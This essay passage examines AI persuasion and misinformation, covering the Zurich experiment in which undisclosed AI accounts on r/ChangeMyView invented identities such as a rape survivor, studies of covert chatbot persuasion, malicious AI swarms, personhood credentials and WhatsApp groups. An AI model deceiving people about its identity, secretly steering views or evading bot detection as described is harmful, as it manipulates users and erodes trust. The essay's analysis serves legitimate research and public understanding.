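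For every post, the models wrote 16 replies, and another model compared them in pairs until one was left. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and the account posted it after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours.

The team reported results for 478 posts:

| Writer of the reply | Replies that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalization | 18.0% | 13–25% |
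| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Guessing at the author's identity added only 1.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error, so the draft gives no good evidence that the profiling helped. It does suggest that the AI accounts did better than nearly all regular users, since the personalized replies ranked in the 99th percentile when compared with people who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year.

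### How far to trust the figures

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the team excluded the 583 that the posters later deleted. People may be less likely to delete a post after thanking a stranger for changing their mind, so the remaining 478 posts could have an unusually high share of deltas. If the three conditions were equal in size, those posts produced about 70 deltas. If the deleted posts produced none, the overall success rate was 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6 percent. The Decoder reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7 percent. Both rates are two to three times the human rate, not three to six times as stated in the draft. But the human rate might also fall if deleted posts were counted, and it's unclear from the draft whether they were.

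The human rate looks plausible. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments, uses an older collection of about a million comments from the same forum, with 11,643 deltas, or 1.1 percent. That collection includes replies to other replies, which win fewer deltas, while the Zurich team counted only direct answers to the original post.

A delta is also a limited measure of persuasion, because it only records that someone politely conceded a point. Nobody checked whether they still held the new view a week later. The users had asked for counterarguments, too. *Change My View?* (2026), which analyses the same forum, notes that its users choose good-faith debate and that polarizing political topics are under-represented. A bot would presumably persuade fewer people on a forum where users hadn't asked for counterarguments.

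Another difficulty is that the accounts lied about who they were. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit let the moderators release. In 43 percent of them, the account claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a traumatic past. About 65 percent appealed to personal experience, and 75 percent cited outside sources. Earlier research that Jaidka and Ahmed cite found that most human counterarguments on the forum make no claim to authority. The size of the gap is uncertain because a language model did the labelling and the human comments came from other threads. Still, the Zurich result probably reflects both good arguments and invented identities and experiences. A human willing to lie as freely might also have been more persuasive than the average user.

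Some users doubted that everyone who awarded a delta was human. The researchers had no way to check, and if other people's bots were awarding deltas, the figures would mean very little.

The researchers reported that no user had ever objected that AI might be writing the team's comments. But by the time the moderators published their list of the team's 34 accounts, Reddit's administrators had apparently removed 21 of them for breaking the site's terms. The administrators were therefore much better at noticing the accounts than the users arguing with them were.

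The experiment supports the modest conclusion that in late 2024, undisclosed AI accounts could argue at least as successfully as ordinary users on a forum where people wanted to hear arguments. The evidence for the sixfold advantage is much weaker.

### The objections, and why the paper never appeared

The team told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. In their post, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the moderators objected that users had never agreed to take part and that the accounts had profiled them. One account had posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators also complained that the ethics commission had approved only arguments based on general values, and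 that the researchers had switched to personalized ones without consulting the commission again. OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the same forum without deceiving anyone.

The researchers answered that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that people on the forum ask for opposing arguments, and that society needed to know the result. Society did need to know, since malicious operators don't publish their success rates, but that doesn't explain why a bot had to pose as a rape survivor. Testing arguments without invented personal experiences would have deceived people less and given results that were easier to interpret.

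It is not clear who should have stopped the study. According to Swissinfo, a researcher presented it to the faculty's ethics committee in April 2024 as one of four tests, and it was the only one with bots. *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that a university spokesperson told 404 Media the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding. After the moderators complained, the principal investigator received a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Then Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. According to *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the university told Research Live that the researchers had decided "of their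 own accord" not to publish, which means other scientists can't check the analysis.

The harm most relevant to a retreat into closed circles is the damage to trust. In comments collected in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told The Washington Post (2025) that he felt violated. He had left most other social media because of its vitriol and joined r/ChangeMyView because its rules kept people civil. The forum was already a retreat for him, but it was open, and its rules had not kept the bots out.

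### Persuasion in controlled experiments

The controlled experiments of 2025 and 2026 all show that AI can persuade people who talk with it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. Personalization mattered less, which fits the Zurich result. In an earlier experiment, however, described in EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion*, people who debated GPT-4 were far more likely to change their opinion than people who debated humans, if the model had their personal data. The larger study deserves more weight, but the benefit of tailoring may depend on how good the data are, and the Zurich accounts could only guess at users' personal details.

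Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 claims the models made and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An operator who optimizes bots for persuasion may therefore lower the quality of information on a forum even without intending to spread falsehoods. AI persuasion can also correct errors. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

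Most of these experiments pay people to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conversations people weren't paid to have. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against their opinion of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single, openly persuasive conversation, held afterwards with another group, shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much.

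The secret version mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the participants never encountered the subject. This explains only part of the weak result. The instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people it reached, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The passages on basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

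A forum bot has neither handicap, because it can search for threads on its subject and nobody finds it odd when it argues at length. The Zurich comments had a median of 226 words, about as many as in the open conversation. So the secret chatbot's weak effect offers little reassurance about Ruth's forum. But a forum bot competes with dozens of other replies, and most users can scroll past it. Its posts may also reach few people. During Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, one percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout.

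Suspicion also gives people some protection against persuasion. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports a survey experiment in which 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party made it 28 percent less persuasive. The model was trying to correct the misconceptions, so the warning also helped preserve false beliefs.

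### From one bot to a swarm

The Zurich accounts left 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, almost always one per thread, so the experiment didn't test what happens when many fake people agree. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe that danger in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026). They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision, and can work across platforms. Older botnets exposed themselves by posting the same thing at the same time. A swarm can avoid that, and its members can spend months becoming familiar figures in a community before they start promoting anything.

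Schroeder and colleagues worry most about what they call synthetic consensus. Many people's combined guesses can be more accurate than an expert's, but only if the guesses are independent. Suppose 100 people vote on whether the supplement works, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 97 percent of the time. If 30 bots join and all vote for the wrong answer, the right answer needs at least 66 human votes to win, which happens only about 13 percent of the time. Anyone who trusts the majority will now usually be wrong, even though none of the 100 people has changed their mind.

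Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional and base much of their case on projections from what agents can already do. The best quantitative evidence on tactics comes from simulations by Filippo Menczer's group at Indiana University, which predate AI swarms. In *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) modelled about 10,000 accounts, linked by who followed whom in a real Twitter network. Each message has a quality and an appeal, which are independent. At each step, an account either posts something new or reposts a message from its feed, favouring messages that are appealing, recent, or popular with the accounts it follows. The researchers then added fake accounts that post only worthless messages and measured the average quality of what everyone else saw.

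| Tactic | Quality, compared with no fake accounts |
|---|---|
| Infiltration: each person has a 10% chance of following each fake account | less than half |
| Flooding: fake messages get a 64-fold boost in engagement | less than 70% |
| Deception: every fake message is as appealing as possible | about 70% |
| Infiltration with either of the others | about 40% |
| All three together | about 30% |

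In the model, fake accounts did the most damage by getting people to follow them. A fake account without human followers is harmless, however much it posts, because its messages appear in nobody's feed. Once a person follows it and reposts a message, that person's followers see the message from someone they chose to follow. Each repost also counts as engagement, which makes further reposts more likely. Fake accounts did more harm when they sought followers among users in general than when they targeted influential people.

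The ranking depends partly on the settings. The researchers tested flooding and deception with a 1 percent chance that a person follows a fake account, a tenth of the chance at the highest level of infiltration. With 100 fake accounts, a person would on average follow one at the lower setting and ten at the higher one, which is a lot. The simulated people also never learn to unfollow an account that posts rubbish. But the basic point holds regardless of these details, since a message has to reach people before it can affect them.

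The model fits Ruth's forum less well than it fits Twitter. Anyone who opens a thread can read every reply, so a bot needs no followers. The members of her chat also see every message, as if they all followed one another, so a fake member would have fully infiltrated the chat from the first day.

### Whether closed groups are safe

A fake member could join the twelve friends' chat only if all of them accepted it, which is unlikely while they know one another in person. Larger groups run a greater risk. If each admission had a 1 percent chance of letting in an impostor, a chat with eleven admissions would have about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one impostor, and an invitation-only forum with 300 admissions would have about a 95 percent chance. AI agents can also build up a reputation over time to earn an invitation. Together, the Zurich accounts earned more than 10,000 points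 of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, so a forum that admitted people based on their record elsewhere might well have invited some of them.

Closed groups sometimes let in the wrong people. In March 2025 the American national security adviser added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, to a chat on the messaging app Signal in which senior officials were planning air strikes on Yemen. Goldberg read along for about two days, and nobody asked who he was, presumably because each official assumed that somebody else had checked.

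An attacker can also take over an existing member's account. In February 2025 Google's security researchers reported that hackers aligned with Russia had altered invitations to Signal groups. Anyone who accepted one linked their own account to the hackers' device, which then received their messages. Neither the hackers nor Goldberg was trying to persuade anyone, so these cases show that outsiders can get in but don't measure what a bot could do there. A bot with Ruth's account could write in her name and learn her style from years of messages.

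Careful vouching also doesn't stop members from pasting a swarm's claims into the chat in good faith. A closed group therefore exposes its members to fewer attempts at manipulation but may make each one more effective. Ruth saw about thirty false claims a week on the forum and sees one in the chat. If she believed 2 percent of the claims on the forum, she picked up 0.6 false beliefs a week. She would pick up as many from the chat only if she believed 60 percent of the false claims her friends passed on, thirty times the rate on the forum.

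The available experiments suggest that trust has a much smaller effect than that. Velez and colleagues found that the secret chatbot shifted people who trusted it about three times as much as people who didn't (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), and this difference could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT was about 1.4 times as persuasive without the warning about bias as with it. People trust an old friend more than any chatbot, so the true factor for the chat may be larger, but a factor of thirty seems too high. Ruth is therefore probably safer from manipulation in the chat.

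This advantage may not last. One planted page can reach Ruth through several friends and seem like several separate opinions. Attackers have also had little reason to study private chats while most people argued in public, but they would have more reason if those people moved to private chats.

### Excluding the bots and keeping the strangers

If the forum could exclude bots, Ruth would not have to choose between avoiding them and hearing from pharmacists. Reddit said after the Zurich case that it had improved its automatic detection. In May 2025 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would use outside companies to check that users were human, and said Reddit did not want to know their names. According to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, volunteer moderators still do much of the daily work. The article also raises the question of why Reddit,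 if it could detect some of the accounts during the study, didn't ban them all until the moderators complained.

Bot detectors have to keep changing, because a swarm can learn to imitate whatever they classify as human behaviour. Another approach is to ask people to prove they are human. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, proposes a scheme that requires an issuer to give each person only one credential. It also requires that nobody can use the credential to trace what that person does online, even if the websites and the issuer compare records.

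Suppose Ruth shows her passport at a government office, which then puts a credential on her phone. When she joins the forum, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one. It also calculates a pseudonym from her secret key and the forum's name. The forum always gets the same pseudonym from her, so she can't open a second account or come back after a ban. Another website gets a different pseudonym, so the two sites can't tell that they share a user. Someone running 1,000 accounts on the forum would need credentials from 1,000 people.

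The best-known system of this kind in use is World ID, from a company co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. People look into a device called the Orb, which photographs their irises to check that they have not registered before. Kenya suspended the scans in 2023 over concerns about privacy and security, and the data protection authorities of Spain and Portugal temporarily stopped them in 2024. Cryptography can hide what people do with a credential afterwards, but they still have to trust whoever examines their eyes or passport at the start, and they can't replace an iris if the data leak.

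Exclusion is harder to solve. Schroeder and colleagues, who want stronger proof of identity, point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, and that dissidents and whistleblowers depend on anonymity. The scheme would protect their anonymity if it worked as designed, but frightened people would have to trust that it did. A patient with an embarrassing illness might also decide asking a question isn't worth a trip to a government office. Using several issuers, including some that don't ask for a passport, would help these people but also let others collect a credential from each. The European Union has chosen official documents, and requires member states to offer a digital identity wallet, with the option of using a pseudonym, by about the end of 2026.

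People can also sell or rent out their credentials. In 2023, news outlets reported a trade in World ID accounts, in which buyers paid people in poorer countries to have their eyes scanned. At $30 each, 1,000 accounts would cost $30,000. A government or a supplement company could afford that, but it is far more than 1,000 accounts cost now, which is almost nothing. Sellers also lose the use of their credentials, which would matter more as more sites required one. Schroeder and colleagues suggest asking people to verify themselves again from time to time, which would force buyers to find the sellers again.

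Credentials would do more against a swarm than against the Zurich experiment, because they limit the number of accounts but don't show who writes the text. With credentials, the Zurich team would have had one account per researcher instead of 34 in total, but a single account could have posted all 1,532 comments over four months at about thirteen a day, a rate a keen human user could match. To prevent this, the forum would also have to limit how much each person posts, or persuade its users to disclose when a machine writes for them.

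## What closed groups do with information: WhatsApp in Brazil and India

Ruth's chat doesn't need personhood credentials, because its twelve members know one another. Hundreds of millions of people already get news and rumours through private chats on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app. *The Effect of Social Media on Voters* (Carney, 2023) puts the number of users in India alone at about 530 million. People use WhatsApp because it is free, uses little data and lets those who can't read or type send voice messages and pictures, not because they wanted to escape bots. Research on it therefore shows how private groups handle information, but not what people lose when they give up an open forum for one.

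### Which WhatsApp groups are closed

Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries*, interviewed 60 people in Nigeria and India. Most belonged to groups in which an administrator adds every member personally. Someone who knows neither the administrator nor a friend of the administrator cannot find out that such a group exists. Very few of the 60 had ever joined a group whose administrator posts an invitation link on the web. A group with a public link looks like a family chat on the phone, but it is a small open network. Many of the political groups that worry journalists have public links.

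Closed groups tend to be small. In 2018, Facebook's *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* reported that most WhatsApp groups there had about six people and that more than 90 percent of messages were between two people.

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. The company therefore can't remove a false claim or attach a note to it. Researchers can't count the false claims in closed groups, but they can join open ones. According to BuzzFeed News' *As Facebook Shows Off Its "Election War Room," A Massive WhatsApp Scandal*, a Brazilian fact-checking project that monitored public groups in 2018 found them as full of misinformation as Facebook. Nobody knows whether the same was true of family chats.

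Strangers can also message anyone whose phone number they have. BuzzFeed News reported an allegation by the newspaper Folha that companies had bought contracts worth up to 12 million reais ($3.2 million) to send bulk political messages before that election. Someone who receives one can forward it to her family, who then get it from a person they trust.

Pasquetto and colleagues asked interviewees to send them suspicious messages they had recently received. Only about a third of the fifty or so examples linked to a news outlet, a website or a social media page. Most were anonymous rumours, some of them texts of more than a thousand words or voice recordings up to ten minutes long. A message without a link gives readers nothing to check it against, and a false attribution can make it more believable. In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed 2,580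 British WhatsApp users true and false news messages and found that attributing a message to BBC News made it more credible.

Pasquetto and colleagues also surveyed phone users in India, Nigeria and Pakistan about false claims such as "Hot coconut water kills cancer cells." In India, 37 percent said they had seen the false claims on messaging apps, compared with 29 percent for true news stories. For newspapers and television, the figures were 15 percent for false claims and 26 percent for true stories. These figures depend on memory, which proved unreliable, as respondents remembered false claims the researchers had just made up about as often as ones that had really circulated.

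### Three weeks without pictures

Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, found a way to reduce the rumours people receive without cutting them off from their friends. On WhatsApp, viral rumours travel mostly as pictures, videos and voice recordings. Before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, the team paid some users to turn off automatic downloads of these files and not to open any for three weeks, until just after the vote. A control group did the same for only three days. Participants sent in weekly screenshots of their storage statistics so the team could check whether they complied. Of the 773 people who enrolled, 732 finished.

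Afterwards, participants read a mixture of true headlines and rumours that fact-checkers had debunked, and said whether they had seen each one and whether they believed it. *The effects of WhatsApp on exposure to misinformation and political attitudes*, an earlier presentation by Ventura and colleagues (2023), gives as an example the rumour that the authorities would annul the ballot of anyone who voted for president but left the other races blank.

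People who had avoided the files recalled 0.38 standard deviations fewer false rumours. Their recall of true news fell much less, so the mix of what reached them had improved. They were no better at telling true from false, and their political polarization and well-being did not change.

Pasquetto and colleagues found that people's memories were unreliable, which is a problem here too. Random errors would affect both groups equally, but people who knew they had avoided pictures for three weeks may have been quicker to assume they had not seen a rumour. This could explain some of the drop in recall.

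The experiment was also too small to find modest changes in belief. If the 732 people were split evenly, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations (2.8 × √(2/366), by a common rule of thumb). Exposure fell by 0.38, so the change in beliefs would have had to be more than half as large to be reliably detected. The average also combines opposite effects. People who used to receive political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at spotting false rumours, while people who had rarely received any became worse. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, so it is only tentative evidence. Light users may have become worse because they had been getting more news than rumour from the pictures.

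The same team then ran a larger trial around the 2024 elections in India, South Africa and Brazil. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* (Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,220 people finished it, 653 of them in India, 742 in South Africa and 825 in Brazil. For four weeks, some avoided pictures, video and audio, and others limited WhatsApp to ten minutes a day. *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, 2024) gives the payments as $15 for filling in surveys and sending screenshots, and another $45 for those who cut down.

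The results largely repeated those from 2022. Participants saw less misinformation and fewer uncivil political arguments, but they also kept up less well with political news. They did not get better at judging what was true, and their political attitudes did not change. This null result is harder to dismiss, since a comparison of 2,220 people that pools the two methods can detect differences of about 0.12 standard deviations. An early analysis found a change in prejudice between identity groups in India, but the abstract of *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* reports no shift in attitudes. Unlike in 2022, participants felt better, particularly those who spent the freed time on offline activities.

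Both trials restricted private messaging, whereas Ruth is moving into it. They also blocked files from family chats and open party groups alike, so they can't show which of these the rumours came from. Ruth now sees one false claim a week instead of thirty, but the trials suggest caution about treating that drop as a gain in knowledge. In Brazil, India and South Africa, seeing fewer rumours for a month did not make people's beliefs measurably more accurate. Most people who see a rumour probably don't believe it, so keeping it from them changes little.

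### What strangers added to a party's group

Kevin Carney studied the opposite change, people joining groups. In the month before the April 2021 state election in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, the two leading parties, the AIADMK and the DMK, were running thousands of WhatsApp groups for individual constituencies. Carney found public links to both parties' groups in 25 constituencies around Chennai. These groups had an average of 94 members, few of whom were likely to know one another.

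Carney recruited 3,056 WhatsApp users through Facebook advertisements and offered each of them a link to a group run by one of the two parties, chosen at random. The software then randomly assigned only those who clicked, about 49 percent, to one of three conditions. Some joined the real group, some joined a copy in which a program forwarded everything the party's officials posted but ordinary members could not write, and the rest joined no group. Including people who ignored the link would have roughly halved the measured effect, because the group could not affect them, and Carney would have needed about four times as many participants to detect it.

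| | Real group | Party posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Posts received per day | 114 | 7 |
| Share of test messages seen within 48 hours | 28% | 23% |
| Gain on a news quiz, compared with no group (points) | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Shift towards the party (standard deviations) | 0.07 | 0.02 |

For the quiz, participants rated how likely nine headlines were to be true. Three came from newspapers, three were rumours that fact-checkers had debunked, and research assistants invented the other three. Members of the real groups gained 0.17 standard deviations, mostly because they were surer of true headlines about the party whose group they had joined. The gain for people who saw only party posts could be due to chance.

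The two conditions differed most on rumours. Compared with people in no group, members of the real groups believed rumours slightly less, and those who saw only party posts believed them slightly more. Neither difference is reliable alone, but the gap between the two conditions would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.010). Conversation between members may have helped them reject rumours that the party's posts did not dispel. Carney mentions that members sometimes check one another's claims, but he could not test whether this explains the gap. Members of the real groups also paid more attention. Carney posted harmless "good morning" pictures, which are common in Indian groups, and members of the real groups saw more of these pictures than people in the copies with only party posts.

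The effect on polarization was mixed. On average, the real groups moved their members a little towards the party that ran them, and people who started out indifferent between the parties moved by 0.20 standard deviations. Two such people who joined opposite groups would have ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart. However, members did not come to dislike the other side more, and joining the group of a party they disliked did not push people much further from it. In an earlier article, *How does social media influence democracy?*, Carney (2022) warned that the two parties grew out of the same political movement, so their supporters may argue less bitterly than people elsewhere. The participants were also unusually well educated, and 93 percent were men.

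Surveys in Brazil suggest the opposite. Kalogeropoulos and Rossini (2025), in *Unraveling WhatsApp group dynamics to understand the threat of misinformation*, found that people in groups where they knew nobody saw, believed and shared more misinformation. *Don't talk to strangers*, which surveyed the same Brazilians twice, found that people in groups with strangers became more misinformed about COVID-19 over time. These are correlations, and people who seek out political groups full of strangers may already be coming to believe what they find there. Carney's random assignment rules out this explanation for the Tamil Nadu results. The results may also differ because officials in Tamil Nadu supplied a steady stream of campaign news, while an anonymous group about a pandemic may have had nothing similar.

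The experiment's lesson is awkward for people choosing a closed circle, because the gain in knowledge came from a group anyone could join, with about 106 posts a day from people who were mostly strangers to one another. They shared a party, or at least an interest in it, so they were not a cross-section of the public. Ruth's friends also offer her conversation, but they have fewer sources to draw on.

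### Corrections from friends

Community Notes don't appear in private chats, so a member has to write or paste in any correction. In *"I Don't Think That's True, Bro!"*, Badrinathan and Chauchard (2023) tested such corrections in an online experiment with about 5,100 people in India. As ThePrint describes it, participants saw one user make a false claim, such as that electronic voting machines had been hacked, and a second user reply. Some replies cited the Election Commission or a fact-checking service. Others offered no evidence, only the phrase in the title.

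Corrections substantially reduced belief in the false claims, even those tied to people's group identities. In most cases a correction with a source worked little better than one without. This helps closed groups, because a friend can object without first finding a source. But an unsourced denial would presumably work against a true claim as well. If Tom's news of the recall reached the chat and one friend replied that she didn't think it was true, the others might well stop worrying.

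Pasquetto and colleagues tested whether it matters who sends a correction. Participants named a close friend or relative, or an acquaintance, who either shared their politics or did not. They read a false claim that suited their own party, then a correction, which they imagined that person had sent. In all three countries, people were more willing to pass on a correction from someone close than from an acquaintance. They were also more willing if the sender shared their politics, and most willing if both were true.

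Closeness made people more willing to pass the correction on, which is different from believing it. It made no difference among people who doubted the correction, and all respondents were reporting what they would do with a hypothetical message. About half of them failed the survey's attention checks, and the randomized comparison itself showed an effect of closeness only among those who passed. The later peer-reviewed version, *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp* (Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues, 2022), suggests that WhatsApp should use these ties to spread the fact-checks already circulating on it. Voice messages changed more minds than text or pictures in India, and probably in Pakistan.

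A friend's correction will probably persuade more too. Ruth knows that her friend is a real person, has no supplement to sell and cares whether she is ill. A stranger on a forum full of bots has to overcome doubts on all three points.

### When people keep quiet

In *Reconsidering Misinformation in WhatsApp Groups*, Kuru, Campbell and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,664 WhatsApp users in the United States, Singapore and Turkey in 2019. People trusted their group more if it was small, consisted of family or close friends, and shared their age, sex, race and politics. Those who trusted their group more said they corrected its members more often, but also thought they were less likely to encounter false information there.

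These two tendencies work in opposite directions, because people who see less risk correct less. In the researchers' model, one more step of trust on a five-point scale goes with 0.26 steps more correcting and 0.24 steps less perceived risk. Each step of perceived risk adds 0.12 steps of correcting, so the net effect of trust is 0.26 − 0.24 × 0.12, or about 0.23 steps more correcting. The benefit of closeness is small, though, because being in a group of family or friends goes with 0.33 steps more trust, which adds less than a tenth of a step of correcting.

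The interviewees may also have described themselves too favourably. Nearly everyone Pasquetto and colleagues interviewed said they were willing to check a doubtful message before forwarding it, but few could describe a recent occasion when they had. Only four routinely corrected others on WhatsApp: two journalists, a librarian and a retired professor. Most would correct only a close friend and felt it was not their place to correct anyone else. Some Nigerians said it would be wrong to correct an elder. One participant thought people who share fake news know what they are doing and said that by objecting, "I would simply look naive."

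British users behaved similarly. *What Explains the Spread of Misinformation in Online Personal Messaging Networks?* (2024) draws on interviews with 102 people and describes a strong norm of avoiding conflict on personal messaging apps. A quarrel with a relative is harder to walk away from than one with a stranger on a forum. When others stay silent, the people least embarrassed to post can dominate the conversation. In *No Room for Dissent*, Williams, Kamra and colleagues studied WhatsApp as a "digital living room" in urban north India and described how the Hindu right was using it.

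The interviews suggest that the size and make-up of a closed group strongly affect whether members object to a rumour. All twelve people in Ruth's chat are friends, so any of them might feel entitled to object. In an extended-family group of forty, many members would be junior to the person who posted the rumour or hardly know him.

### Why a persuasive correction may never arrive

For Ruth to give up a false belief, somebody must know that it is false, say so and be believed. Friends probably have an advantage only in being believed. Suppose, as before, that each person has a 1 percent chance of knowing that a claim is false and that half of those who know will speak up. Suppose also that Ruth believes a friend three times out of four and a stranger one time out of four.

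| Where Ruth meets the claim | Someone corrects it | Ruth believes the correction | Ruth drops the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with eleven friends | 5% | 75% | 4% |
| Forum thread with 50 real readers | 22% | 25% | 6% |
| Forum thread with 500 real readers | 92% | 25% | 23% |

The two levels of belief are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Even if Ruth believed her friends every time, they would correct her in only 5 percent of cases, compared with 23 percent for the busy forum. Once bots have driven most real readers away, the chat is about as good as the forum.

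As before, the calculation makes the chat look better than it is, because friends tend to know the same things and, in Burt's image of an echo, repeat one another's views. If none of them has seen the true version, none can share it, however brave they are and however much Ruth trusts them. Pasquetto and colleagues point out that divisive claims usually circulate among people who already agree, so members who might volunteer as fact-checkers mostly see claims that suit their side.

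Forwarding a message, like pasting a screenshot, also doesn't bring along any correction made to it. If a rumour has passed through four chats and members of the first debunk it, someone has to pass the correction on three times before it reaches the fourth. If that happens half the time at each step, the correction reaches the fourth chat one time in eight. WhatsApp labels forwarded messages, which may stop recipients from mistaking a rumour for a friend's own opinion, but the label doesn't show where the rumour came from.

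### Tiplines

A tipline is a number to which anyone can forward a doubtful message. Fact-checkers investigate it and reply, or a chatbot sends back an existing fact-check. In 2018 Comprova, a project of 24 Brazilian media organisations, ran one for the presidential election. Burgos's *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil* describes the typical message people sent in as a real photograph of electronic ballot boxes, taken out of context to suggest fraud, with a text that mixed true and false accusations against the opposing party and urged everyone to share it.

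A tipline lets a member of a closed group forward a message to fact-checkers without letting them into the chat. The fact-checkers never see who else is in the group or what they say. The member can then post the answer in the chat as a correction from a friend, the kind that people in the experiment by Pasquetto and colleagues were most willing to pass on.

A tipline also lets Ruth's friends get a false claim corrected when none of them knows it is false, as long as one of them doubts it enough to forward it. If each of the eleven has a 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 69 percent. If each would bring the answer back to the chat only half the time, the chance that Ruth hears it is 43 percent, provided that the fact-checkers have an answer. The estimate for the chat alone was 5 percent.

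Correction within a group depends on someone doubting the message first. Kuru and colleagues found that people who trust their group see less risk of false information in it, so the groups most willing to listen to a correction may be the slowest to ask for one. Members' doubts are also hardly independent, because friends who all like the same supplement will all let the same claim about it pass. Comprova's collection consists of messages that Brazilians found suspicious, so it would miss a rumour that everybody believed.

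Fact-checkers can tell Ruth whether a picture is genuine or a study exists, but they don't know her prescriptions, and Tom might. A tipline also deals only with claims that have already reached the chat. If none of the twelve has heard that the manufacturer recalled her tablets, nobody will have a message about it to forward to the tipline.

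## What people lose and gain by leaving open feeds: the Facebook deactivation experiments

Researchers can measure how much news Ruth misses after leaving her forum. In a deactivation experiment, they pay randomly chosen users to switch off an account for some weeks and compare them with users who keep using theirs. The best-known trials concern Facebook, and no other randomized studies resemble Ruth's move as closely.

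Facebook is only partly an open network. Users choose their friends, but strangers also reach them through public pages, groups, comments and posts that friends share. Leaving it cuts people off from friends and acquaintances as well as strangers, whereas nearly everyone on Ruth's forum was a stranger to her.

### Six weeks for $150

In the first large American trial, held before the 2018 midterm elections, researchers randomly assigned 2,897 people to stay on Facebook or leave it for a month. Those assigned to leave then scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on questions about recent news. Their opinions on political issues moved 0.10 standard deviations closer to the other party's. Their dislike of the other party fell by 0.06 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance.

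Two years later, some of the same economists joined researchers at Meta for a much larger trial before the presidential election. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27 percent received $150 to stay away for the six weeks before election day, and the rest received $25 to stay away for one week. Because both groups stayed away for the first week, the trial measures the effect of five further weeks.

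About 15 to 20 percent of the six-week group still looked at their account on a typical day, compared with about 90 percent before the trial. The researchers scaled up the measured effects to adjust for this. The $150 offer cut daily use by about 83 percent, so if it lowered a score by 0.083 standard deviations, they would estimate that leaving completely lowers it by 0.10.

Participants could still use Messenger and WhatsApp. They gave up the feed and kept their private chats, much as Ruth did.

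Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the main sample. The researchers weighted the results to match Facebook's American users on party, race, education and activity, but weighting can't correct for other ways in which people willing to give up Facebook for $150 differ from other users. Meta also paid for the study, though the academics had final say over the text and analysis, and Meta could not block publication. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous but thought that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

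### Where the time went

Some participants let the researchers record which apps they used. Those in the one-week group spent about 43 minutes a day on Facebook's mobile app after they returned. People who stayed away spent about two more minutes a day on Instagram, eight more on other social apps such as YouTube and Twitter, and one more on news apps. These increases account for about a quarter of the time they saved. The rest went to other apps and to activities the researchers could not observe.

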